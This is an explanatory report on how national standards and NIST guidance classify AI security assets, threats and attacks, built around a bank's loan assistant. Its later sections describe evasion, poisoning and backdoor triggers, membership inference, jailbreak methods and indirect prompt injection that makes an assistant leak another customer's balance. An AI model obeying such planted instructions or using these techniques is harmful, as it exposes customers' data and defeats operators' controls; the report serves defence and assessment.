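# National standards for the security assessment of AI systems: how they classify attacks, assets and risks

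## What these standards are and the terms they use

A security assessment of an AI system is a systematic check of what an attacker could do, how much harm would follow and whether the protections hold. Governments and standards bodies in the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union have begun to publish documents on how to do one. The documents classify attacks, list what needs protecting and rank the results by seriousness. Some also set tests with pass marks. Most are voluntary, and many are guidance or drafts.

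Rules for the security of ordinary software existed long before rules for AI. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argued that AI is in essence software, so established standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, carry over if someone explains how to apply them. They also identified limits to this approach. A machine-learning model learns from so much data that nobody can check it all by hand, and an attacker can slip bad examples in. The model also sometimes makes wrong predictions without any interference, so an attack can look like an ordinary mistake. In 2023, existing standards offered little guidance on tracing where data and model components came from or on measuring robustness.

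### How an assessment reasons

A bank's website might have a chat assistant for questions about loans. The assistant runs on a language model that the bank rents from a supplier. When a customer asks about early repayment, a search program finds the relevant passages in a document store of loan terms and brochures and passes them to the model along with the bank's standing instructions. The assistant can also call an account tool, a program that returns a customer's balance and repayment schedule.

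An assessor would go through this system in six steps:

1. List the assets. These include the customers' account data, the loan documents, the standing instructions and the password with which the assistant logs in to the account tool.
2. Identify the attacks on them. Someone might change an interest rate in a loan document, or hide a sentence in a brochure that orders the assistant to fetch another customer's balance.
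3. Estimate the risk. How easily could an outsider get a brochure into the store, and what would a leaked balance cost the bank and the customer?
4. Choose protections. The bank could let only two employees add documents, and could set the account tool to refuse any request about an account other than the logged-in customer's.
5. Test. Testers plant brochures with hidden orders, count how often the assistant obeys, and see whether the account tool still refuses.
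6. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so accepts the risk that remains, orders more work or keeps the assistant offline.

The chain is older than AI, and standards bodies divide it differently. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish a general standard for information security risk, number 27005. Under that standard (ISO/IEC, 2022), an organisation assesses the consequences first, then the likelihood, then the level of risk. It compares that level with its own criteria and ranks the results before choosing protections. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, uses "risk assessment" to cover both finding threats and mitigating them. In the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),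 the US government's agency for measurement and standards, the definitions under *risk analysis* require an assessor to take into account the protections already in place or planned.

The difference is easy to overlook and can mislead readers. "Low risk" might describe the bank's assistant as the supplier delivered it, or the same assistant behind its access rules, so two assessors could correctly give the same system opposite grades.

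### Asset, threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

An asset is anything in or around an AI system whose loss, theft or alteration would do harm, such as the assistant's password for the account tool. Official glossaries define assets more broadly than data and machines. NIST's *asset* entry includes people, and *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes relationships and reputation.

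A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset, whether or not anyone intends it. Most of the definitions in NIST's *threat* entry cover any circumstance or event that could do damage, for instance through the disclosure or destruction of information. An outsider who wants to read other people's balances is a threat to the bank, and so is a clerk who might delete half the document store by mistake.

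A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack can use. For example, the assistant receives the bank's instructions and the retrieved documents as one text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only use as information.

An attack is a deliberate act that carries out a threat, such as planting the brochure with the hidden order. The definition in CISA's glossary includes the phrase "intentional act". The ISO/IEC definition, which O'Reilly's *Terms and Definitions* reprints, covers any attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to use it without permission. Under both definitions an attempt is enough, so planting the brochure is an attack even if the assistant ignores it.

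Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For the bank, that means the chance that someone successfully plants such a brochure, combined with the damage from the leak. The most common definition in NIST's *risk* entry is that risk is "a function of" impact and likelihood. It doesn't specify the function, so the assessor chooses one. One bank may multiply incidents per year by money lost per incident. Another may use a grid that gives a grade for each pair of ratings, such as "unlikely" and "severe". A small leak every month and the loss of the whole customer file once in a century could get equal scores by the first method and very different grades by the second.

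These terms vary in meaning, even within one agency's glossary, so anyone comparing two national documents has to begin with their definitions. The glossary's entry for *risk* has more than twenty definitions from US government publications. One comes from cryptography and concerns the probability that a forged message passes a check. Another, which ISO also uses, is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In the entry for *threat*, one publication defines the term as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is one of the two components of risk as most of the other publications define it.

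### Kinds of national document

Strictly speaking, a national standard is a document that a country's recognised standards body has adopted. National guidance comes from a government agency and sets out terms or methods without that formal status. The code on the cover usually shows which type a document is.

| Document | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| GB (China) | Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Mandatory |
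| GB/T (China) | SAC | Recommended |
| GB/Z (China) | SAC | For reference only |
| TC260 technical document (China) | Committee TC260 | Guidance, often a forerunner of a GB/T |
| GOST R (Russia) | Rosstandart | Voluntary, with exceptions |
| PNST (Russia) | Rosstandart | Preliminary, for three years at most |
| NIST report (United States) | NIST | Guidance |
| EN (Europe) | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | Voluntary for users; national bodies must adopt it |

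According to Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System*, China's rules call for a mandatory standard where the requirements protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or meet basic needs of economic and social management. Other standards are recommended and have the code GB/T. These include the country's central standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, and a standard on assessing machine-learning algorithms, GB/T 42888-2023, although one might expect AI security standards to be mandatory.

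A recommended standard can still influence what providers do. TC260, the SAC's national committee on cybersecurity, drafted GB/T 45654-2025 mainly for services that can shape public opinion, and meant it to support their registration with the authorities. A provider that has to register therefore has good reason to follow it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). But in the preface, CSET called it unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fast Chinese firms compete and release new models.

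TC260's own technical documents matter because they can lead to national standards, as the history of this standard shows. The committee published a first version under its own number, TC260-003, in early 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the final text took effect on 1 November 2025. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes such technical documents as preparatory material, or as "quasi-standards" where no national standard exists yet. The content can change between versions. For example, TC260-003 required firms that built on someone else's foundation model to use one registered with the authorities, but the draft national standard dropped that requirement. The committee still issues such documents. *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications*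 (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, concerns one from 19 May 2026.

GB/Z documents are the faster option for technology that is still developing. According to SESEC's summary of rules the SAC issued in April 2025, a committee has twelve months to finish one and needs a simple majority, compared with eighteen months and two thirds for a recommended standard. The cover has no implementation date because implementation is not required. The SAC may later turn the document into a full standard.

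Russia has a comparable pair of document types, full national standards (GOST R) and preliminary ones (PNST). Rosstandart, the federal agency for technical regulation and metrology, approves both. The 2015 law *On Standardization in the Russian Federation* makes their use generally voluntary, with separate rules for fields such as defence products, nuclear safety and the protection of state secrets. Preliminary standards are used to gather practical experience. A technical committee may also propose a draft as a preliminary standard when it cannot reach consensus on adopting it as a full one.

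The AI committee, TC 164, has produced both full and preliminary standards. Rosstandart's *GOST R 71476-2024* (2024), a full standard, takes its AI vocabulary from an ISO/IEC text. Rosstandart's *PNST 836-2023* (2023), a preliminary standard, dates from December 2023, so under the three-year limit it should expire or be replaced around the start of 2027.

NIST's reports on AI, among them NIST AI 100-2 on attacks against machine learning, bind nobody unless a law or a contract says so.

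In Europe, by contrast, regional standards automatically become national ones. CEN covers most fields, CENELEC covers electrical engineering and ETSI covers telecommunications. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*, the national bodies of 34 countries must adopt each European Standard and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. Under the policy in CEN's *Implementation of European Standards*, they also may not modify the text. Estonia's edition of the ETSI baseline, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), came into force 23 days after ETSI adopted the original; other countries had until 30 September 2026. These duties apply only to the standards bodies, and companies can choose whether to follow a standard. They have a strong incentive to follow a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission requested and cited in the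 EU's Official Journal, because companies that follow it are presumed to meet the law.

ISO and IEC are above the national bodies. Their joint subcommittee SC 27 handles information security, and SC 42 handles AI. National committees are often divided the same way. TC 164 (2024) describes itself as the Russian mirror of SC 42. CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for each field, JTC 13 for cybersecurity and JTC 21 for AI.

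### Safety and security

English speakers tend to use "security" for protection against people who mean harm and "safety" for protection against accidents. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so translators have to choose. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), a translation of an early TC260 survey, mostly uses "security". For GB/T 45654-2025, CSET chose "safety" because it judged that the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, although the drafters' own English title is "Basic security requirements". SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025) refers to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) as the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework", so readers could mistake it for a different document.

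Russian also has one word for both security and safety, *bezopasnost* (безопасность), whose parts mean "absence of danger". *Security in Slavic* (Makarova, Nesset and Janda, 2025) checked how Russian rendered the first hundred examples of each English word in a collection of translated texts. The root of *bezopasnost* appeared in 95 cases for "security" and 89 for "safety". Russian engineers separate the two with an adjective, using "information" *bezopasnost* for security and "functional" *bezopasnost* for safety. PNST 836-2023 cites both information security and functional safety standards.

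The single word affects what goes into a standard. Under the heading of model safety, GB/T 45654-2025 requires a provider to inspect its model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted by an attacker. Under the same heading, at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed kinds of risky content. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) traces the concern about content to the Chinese leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The two requirements have little technical connection. For example, the bank's assistant could easily meet the 90 percent threshold and still follow an instruction hidden in a brochure.

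English-language documents have some of the same problem. Bezombes and colleagues found that the two European committees understood AI cybersecurity differently. JTC 13 took it in a narrow sense, as protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of assets, which means keeping them secret, unaltered and usable. JTC 21 took it in a broad sense that also covers qualities such as accuracy, human oversight and explainability.

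From here on, "security" has the narrow meaning, and "safety" covers accidents and harmful output that nobody set out to cause. Where a Chinese or Russian document mixes the two, this report chooses the word based on what the requirement covers, even if the translated title uses the other one. The same harm can fall under either term. If the bank's assistant invents dangerous financial advice on its own, that is a safety failure, but if a customer tricks it into giving that advice against the bank's instructions, that is an attack and belongs under security.

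## Assets: what has to be protected in an AI system

An assessor can only protect what is on the list of assets, and many companies have no complete list. Kirill Levkin, a project manager at the Russian software group Softline, pointed out in September 2026 in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Russia's official newspaper, that a company can't close a vulnerability in a system it doesn't know it has. AI makes the list harder to maintain because employees upload documents, code and customer data to public chatbots, often without the security department's knowledge, and companies connect their own assistants to e-mail, customer records and accounting systems.

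### Assets, components and the attack surface

An asset is anything whose loss, theft or alteration would do harm. A component is a part of the system, such as the search program in the bank's assistant. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something in, get something out or change how the system behaves. For the bank's assistant, it includes the chat window, the page where employees upload brochures, and the connection to the account tool.

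The same thing can be a component, an asset and part of the attack surface. The document store is a component of the assistant. It is an asset because a changed interest rate would mislead customers, and it is part of the attack surface because brochures from outside are stored in it. Customers' balances are an asset but neither a component of the assistant nor a way into it. The chat window is a way in but not an asset, because a thief would gain nothing from a copy of it.

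A supplier can list a product's components without knowing anything about the buyer, but listing the assets requires knowing how the product will be used, because the harm depends on the use. For example, the same language model could answer loan questions at the bank and suggest names for pets on a hobby website. The components would be nearly identical, but a leak of the conversations would be serious only at the bank.

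### What the national documents list

The most detailed list of components comes from the Russian Federation, in a draft national standard on the secure development of AI software. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences wrote it for TC 362, the standards committee on information protection. Vartan Padaryan and two colleagues from the institute presented the draft in May 2026, and described their plan to have it adopted that year as optimistic. Under the draft, software that implements AI consists of:

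- the model, meaning its weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine its answers;
- software through which other programs communicate with the model;
- the run-time environment, which loads and runs the model and includes guardrails, the mechanisms that restrict its behaviour;
- extensions, such as retrieval (the document search in the bank's assistant), calls to other programs, and agents, which use a model to choose and carry out actions;
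- in some cases, training software, such as tools for preparing datasets and tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces a model processes.

Training software is on the list only if the developer advertises that customers can train models while using the product. If the bank's supplier rents out only a finished model, its training tools would not count as part of the product, but the draft would still regulate them as part of the supplier's development process.

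This is a list of software, so it omits training data, which the draft covers in a separate process for managing datasets. An assessor who used the list as an inventory of assets would also miss the loan documents and the customers' balances.

The country's security regulator, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), starts from threats instead. FSTEC maintains a public database of threats and vulnerabilities, and in December 2025 it added a section on AI. According to the news site www1.ru, the section names four technologies whose weaknesses attackers can exploit: machine-learning models, training datasets, retrieval, and LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. It also describes ways to attack:

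- exploiting vulnerabilities in AI frameworks, the software libraries for building and running models;
- changing system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) or the configuration of agents;
- flooding a service with requests until its quota runs out.

The second list adds training datasets, system prompts, agent configurations and the quota itself, so an assessor needs both lists.

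FSTEC's section has more force than the draft standard. Organisations legally required to protect their information systems must use the database to identify the threats they face, www1.ru reported. Developers who supply government agencies or critical infrastructure must also take it into account.

Other Russian documents divide assets into broader categories. Russia's new method for testing AI systems has three "objects of protection": software, data and the model. Anton Basharin of Swordfish Security, who leads a working group in a Russian consortium on AI security, presented the method and gave paragraph 60 of FSTEC's Order 117 as its starting point. That paragraph covers data, models, their parameters and processes.

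The recommendations announced in the Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) come closest to the loan assistant example, since they are meant for banks and other financial firms. A diagram in them follows an AI system from data preparation to operation. It shows the training data, the test data, the model, its documentation and source code, the queries the system receives and the conclusions it produces. The queries and conclusions are easy to leave out of an inventory because they exist only once the system is running.

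EN 304 223, ETSI's European baseline standard, does not list the assets to be protected, and it defines "training data" and "system prompt" but not "asset". It requires organisations to draw up a comprehensive inventory of their own assets, including how these depend on and connect to one another. This duty applies to developers, system operators (who deploy or maintain a system) and data custodians (who control data permissions and look after data integrity). All of them must be able to track, authenticate and secure their assets, and control versions of them.

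Other provisions in the standard indicate what belongs in the inventory. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts. Access controls must cover models, data, the pipelines that process the data, and the interfaces that other programs use to call the model. When an organisation retires a system, it must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

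System operators also have to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and ETSI recommends, but does not require, that they be able to restore a "known good state". This is difficult because datasets and models change so often that malicious changes are hard to tell from legitimate updates, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). Its guidance therefore recommends recording who changed what and when. It advises keeping separate records for datasets and models, since one dataset can feed several models and one model can learn from several datasets.

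A fixed list is easier to check, but it goes out of date. Basharin's slides leave retrieval and agents for the next version of the Russian Federation's testing method, although the bank's simple assistant already depends on retrieval. ETSI's open-ended duty avoids that problem, but two banks with the same assistant could both comply with it and still have very different inventories.

### Which property matters for which asset

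Most assets need some confidentiality, integrity and availability, but one of these usually matters most because its loss is the hardest to notice or undo.

For training data, that property is integrity. A model's behaviour comes from its data, so a false example can affect the weights, and the effect can remain after someone deletes the example. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. If someone later reports that attackers tampered with a website in March, the developer can check whether the dataset contains pages collected from that site in that month.

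Integrity can also fail without an attacker. The NCSC notes that data can become corrupted in storage or during transfer without an error message, and that the errors will probably carry over into the model.

For the weights of a commercial model, confidentiality usually comes first, because a model that was expensive to train can be copied at little cost. If an attacker deletes or changes the weights, the supplier can restore a backup, but it can't take back a stolen copy. The thief can also query the copy without limit and use it to look for inputs that will fool the original. Even knowing a model's architecture or training data helps an attacker build more effective attacks, according to the NCSC.

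A service mainly needs to be available. Suppose the bank pays its supplier for 50,000 requests a day. If an attacker sends 50,000 pointless questions early in the morning, no customer gets an answer until the next day, even though the attacker hasn't stolen or changed anything.

Encryption keeps a file secret. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, reveals alterations, because changing even one number in the file gives a different code. Spare capacity and limits on each customer's requests keep a service running. None of these protections can replace the others. For example, a hash doesn't reveal theft, because copying a file of weights leaves its hash unchanged, and encryption doesn't remove a false example that was already in the data.

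These pairings are only a starting point for an assessor, because the threats listed by the Bank of Russia include the theft of training data as well as its poisoning, and the substitution of a model as well as the disclosure of information about it. If a supplier wants to train a model on a bank's own data, confidentiality matters as much as integrity because the data describe real customers, so the recommendation is to hand over only cleaned, anonymised or synthetic data.

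### An inventory for the bank's assistant

The table applies all this to the loan assistant. "Russian draft" means the draft standard on secure development, and "FSTEC" means the AI section of the threat database.

| Asset | Owner | Property most at stake | Documents that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Supplier | Confidentiality | ETSI, Russian draft, FSTEC, Bank of Russia |
| Training data | Supplier | Integrity | ETSI, FSTEC, Bank of Russia |
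| Run-time software and guardrails | Supplier | Integrity | Russian draft; FSTEC, only as AI frameworks |
| Standing instructions (system prompt) | Bank, web team | Integrity | ETSI, FSTEC |
| Loan documents and search index | Bank, lending department | Integrity | Russian draft and FSTEC, under retrieval |
| Password for the account tool | Bank, IT department | Confidentiality | ETSI, only through the permissions it gives |
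| Customers' account data | Bank, accounts department | Confidentiality | ETSI, only as sensitive data in general |
| Conversation logs | Bank, customer service | Confidentiality | ETSI; Bank of Russia, as queries and conclusions |
| Chat service and its request quota | Supplier and bank | Availability | FSTEC; Bank of Russia, through denial of service |

The documents agree that the model must be protected, but they cover account data least, although its leak would hurt customers most. ETSI's general duty to protect sensitive data includes account data, but its examples are training and test data. This is probably because older security rules already cover customer records and passwords. An assessor who worked only from the AI documents would examine the model carefully but could overlook customers' account balances.

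The owner column shows how little of the AI the bank controls. The bank can't inspect the supplier's weights or training data, so for those rows it has to rely on its contract. The Bank of Russia recommends contract terms that make the supplier liable for security failures and oblige it to report vulnerabilities and incidents promptly. For the remaining rows, the bank needs to name someone responsible. The NCSC advises making people accountable for creating or maintaining particular assets, so a real inventory would name individuals where the table lists departments.

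Under ETSI's standard, ownership also determines which duties apply. The bank is a system operator because it deploys the assistant, and a data custodian for the loan documents. It is arguably also a developer, because ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts an AI system as one, and the bank wrote the instructions and connected the search program and the account tool. The provisions on documenting prompts are addressed to developers, so a bank that saw itself only as an operator could conclude that they applied to the supplier, who has never seen the bank's prompt.

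A table also can't easily show how assets depend on one another, which ETSI wants the inventory to include. The password is worth protecting only because it gives access to the balances. If the bank connected the same password to a payment system, the password's row would look the same, but losing it would do far more damage.

### Hard cases

A **system prompt** is an asset, but its secrecy often matters less than people assume. A leak does little harm if the bank's instructions read "answer politely and only about loans", but it is more serious if they also contain a discount limit or a password. A 2025 talk at the Russian conference РусКрипто (RusCrypto) listed confidential data in system instructions as a separate threat. It is safer to keep such data out of the prompt than to rely on the prompt staying secret.

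Altering the system prompt is more dangerous, since a single added sentence can change every answer. ETSI therefore recommends logging changes to system prompts. However, such a log does not detect attacks that change the assistant's behaviour without altering this asset. If a hidden instruction in a brochure causes the model to ignore its system prompt, the stored prompt stays as the bank wrote it and the log records no change.

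**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The search program computes one for each passage in the document store and one for the customer's question, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The bank can recompute lost embeddings from the documents, but if an attacker replaces them, a question about early repayment could bring up the wrong passage even though every document is still correct. The РусКрипто talk also listed this threat.

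How much secrecy embeddings need depends on the text they were made from. Embeddings of public brochures need hardly any. If the store also held letters from customers, the embeddings of those letters would carry information about them and would need the same protection as the letters themselves. Basharin lists the leakage of embeddings among the topics that the Russian Federation's testing method does not yet cover.

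**Conversation logs** exist partly because of security rules. ETSI's standard requires system operators to log what users and the system do, so that they can investigate incidents. For a bank with an AI assistant, these logs are a new asset to protect, because customers may write to the assistant about a divorce or a lost job. The standard also requires the bank to tell customers how it uses and stores their data, including whether employees read it. A draft order that Russia's FSTEC published in July 2026 would add protections for the use of AI to the country's rules on personal data.

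If the bank later uses the logs as training data, their integrity also becomes a concern, because any customer can add to the training set by writing in the chat.

An **agent's credentials** are the passwords and keys with which it uses other systems. An attacker can exploit them without stealing them. If the assistant follows the hidden order in the brochure, it logs in with its own valid password and fetches the other customer's balance, even though the password has remained confidential. The possible damage depends on how much the credentials allow. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs and to assess the risk. Many companies instead grant broad access rights. In *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian Federation's official newspaper, Levkin described firms that do this for convenience.

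Anyone can download the weights of a **public model**, so nobody can steal them in any meaningful sense, but they are still an asset. If the bank replaced its rented model with a public one, it would need to know that its copy was the one the developer released. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check them. The Bank of Russia recommends verifying integrity along the whole supply chain, with tools certified under FSTEC's scheme. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer computed the hash, so this check wouldn't detect a backdoor that was already there.

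Openness also helps attackers, who can develop an attack on their own copy of the model and then use it against the bank's. The NCSC calls this a transfer attack and considers models built by further training a known public model particularly vulnerable.

This further training produces its own assets, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. Suppose the weights in one layer of a model form a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The bank leaves *W* unchanged and trains two much smaller tables: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A*, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For this layer, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in *W*.

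The base model remains public, but the adapter may have been trained on confidential letters and so may need to stay secret. It is also small and easy to swap. Someone who replaced it could change how the assistant behaves without changing the base model's hash, so the bank has to list and check the adapter separately.

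## How the United States classifies attacks

Once the bank has its inventory, it needs to know how someone could attack the items on it. The main American guide to such attacks is NIST AI 100-2, whose current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The guide is voluntary, and NIST intends it to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary.

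The guide covers only attacks that exploit the way machine learning picks up statistical patterns from data. If a thief guesses the password for the account tool, or breaks into the supplier's server and copies the weights, older cybersecurity classifications apply, so the bank needs those as well as the guide.

### Five questions about an attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the answers to five questions:

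1. What type of system is it? Predictive AI sorts or scores things, such as e-mails or loan applications. Generative AI produces text, images or other content.
2. At what stage does the attack happen? It can come during training, which includes later fine-tuning, or during deployment, when people use the finished model.
3. What is the attacker's goal? An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable access. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information. For generative systems there is a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has set.
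4. What can the attacker control? This might be some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, the inputs, or documents that the model reads while running. Many attackers can only send queries.
5. What does the attacker know? In a white-box attack they know everything about the system, in a black-box attack little or nothing, and in a grey-box attack something in between.

The hidden instruction in the loan brochure is an attack on a generative system during deployment. Its goal is to breach privacy, since the attacker wants to see another customer's balance. The attacker needs control of one document that the model will read, but no knowledge of the model.

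White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testers imitate them to find out how a system holds up against the best-informed opponent.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | The input |
| Energy-latency attack (inputs that take far more computation than usual) | Deployment | Availability | Queries |
| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Part of the training data |
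| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Mainly integrity | Training data and later inputs |
| Model poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | The model's parameters |
| Membership inference, model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Direct prompting attack | Deployment | Any of the four | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Documents or web pages the model reads |

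### Evasion

The bank might also have a predictive model that checks photos of identity cards when people open an account. In an evasion attack, a forger who wants a fake card to pass alters the photo without changing the model, ideally so slightly that a person wouldn't notice.

Researchers write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Here *x* is the original photo, *δ* is the change to it, *f* is the model and *t* is the answer the forger wants. ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The forger looks for the smallest change that produces the answer *t*. An attacker who only needs a wrong answer can replace the condition with *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

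For example, a model that looks at only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b*, might compute the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 10. A score above 0 means "forged". The fake card has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so its score is 3 + 12 − 10 = 5, and the model rejects it.

The forger could lower the score by exactly 5 by darkening only the second pixel, by 1.25. A smaller change is enough if the forger darkens both pixels in proportion to their weights, 3 and 4. Darkening *a* by 0.6 and *b* by 0.8 gives a score of 1.2 + 8.8 − 10 = 0, and the card passes. The size of this change is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, the smallest that works.

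Real photos make the forger's task easier because they have so many pixels. If a photo had 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 3 or −3, changing every pixel by less than 0.0002 would be enough to move the score by 5, and nobody would see the difference.

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so a white-box attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the result most. The attacker then changes the input in that direction in one or more steps. A black-box attacker can estimate the direction from the model's outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target.

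Real attackers often use simple tricks instead of calculating the smallest possible change. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 evasion attempts that used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them by people wearing masks. A bank that tested its card checker only with calculated changes could therefore miss the attacks it is most likely to face.

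### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for example by offering a manipulated model for others to download. Model poisoning can also happen in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, because a participant can send a harmful update.

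Availability poisoning makes a model worse for almost everyone. If an attacker labelled thousands of genuine cards as forged, the card checker might reject so many customers that the bank would have to switch it off. Targeted poisoning changes the result only for a few chosen cases, such as one fake card. The bank would probably notice availability poisoning in its ordinary accuracy figures, but not targeted poisoning.

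A backdoor works for any input that contains a trigger. The forger might add photos of fake cards with a small green dot in one corner to the training data, all labelled "genuine". The model learns to associate the dot with genuine cards, so it accepts any fake card with the dot. The model behaves normally on cards without the dot, and a tester who doesn't know about the dot would have little reason to try it.

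In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the content of examples but doesn't control their labels, which someone else assigns correctly. This is more realistic than an attack that requires control of the labels, but it typically takes more poisoned examples.

An attacker can poison a model by altering a tiny share of its training data. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) gives a figure of about 0.001 percent, or 10,000 documents out of a billion. Developers of large models collect text from across the web, so an attacker may be able to buy a domain on a published list of training sources and replace its content.

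Documented attacks outside the laboratory are less subtle. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within 24 hours, after users poisoned it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from what strangers sent them. The bank's assistant would do the same if it were trained on its conversation logs.

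### Privacy attacks

Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" more broadly than usual. The term covers personal data and the secrecy of a model's weights and design, which older cybersecurity documents would call confidentiality.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for instance if the data came from patients with a rare disease. One common method uses the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's answer is. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that it was among them.

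For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the card checker gives a genuine card a 95 percent probability of being genuine, the loss is about 0.05. If it gives another genuine card 40 percent, the loss is about 0.92. An attacker using a loss threshold of 0.2 would guess that the first card was in the training data and the second wasn't.

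Data reconstruction attacks recover the content of training records. Property inference reveals facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of people from one group. Model extraction uses queries to learn about the model's architecture or parameters, often to prepare for a white-box attack.

Generative models can also repeat what they have learned or read. In one set of results, certain models revealed e-mail addresses at rates above 8 percent, though they sometimes attributed them to the wrong person. In another, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 percent of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. For the bank's assistant, these attacks could expose the loan documents and the standing instructions, even though neither was training data.

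The best-established protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness to training. In its original form, it guarantees that any result is at most *e*^*ε* times as likely with a given person's record in the data as without it. A smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee but tends to make the model less accurate.

At *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns almost nothing about one person. The US Census Bureau used *ε* = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which gives a factor of about 330 million. A guarantee that loose is a poor measure of the actual risk, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also measuring leakage directly, by attacking the model. Differential privacy isn't designed to prevent model extraction, and it has performed poorly against property inference.

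### Direct prompting attacks

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's user and types the attack into the chat. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. Other direct prompting attacks aim to extract the system prompt or make the model misuse its tools.

Prompt injection is defined more narrowly as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt written by someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. A customer who tells the bank's assistant to ignore its standing instructions is using direct prompt injection. Someone who queries a model with no system prompt can still jailbreak it, but this isn't prompt injection because there are no designer's instructions to override.

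Many manual jailbreaks exploit one of two weaknesses. Some make the model's goals conflict. For example, asking it to play a character with no rules can set following instructions against refusing harmful requests. Others use a form of language that the model can process but that its safety training didn't cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

Attackers can also automate the search. One model writes attack prompts, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the answer breaks the rules. The attacker needs only query access to all three. Some attacks begin with harmless questions and extend over many turns, so a filter that checks each message separately could miss them.

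### Indirect prompt injection and agents

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read. The user is often the victim. For example, if someone hides an instruction in a brochure that a bank's assistant reads, a customer who asks the assistant about early repayment could trigger it.

Instructions and data reach the model together. Vassilev and colleagues compare this underlying weakness with the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant only for data.

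The planted text can slow the service by instructing the model to carry out a long task before every answer. It can make the model give false summaries or hide certain sources. It can also instruct the model to send private data to a web address that the attacker controls. Researchers have shown that a single poisoned document in a retrieval system's store can serve several such purposes, and that an injected e-mail could spread like a computer worm if an assistant forwards it to everyone in the user's contact list.

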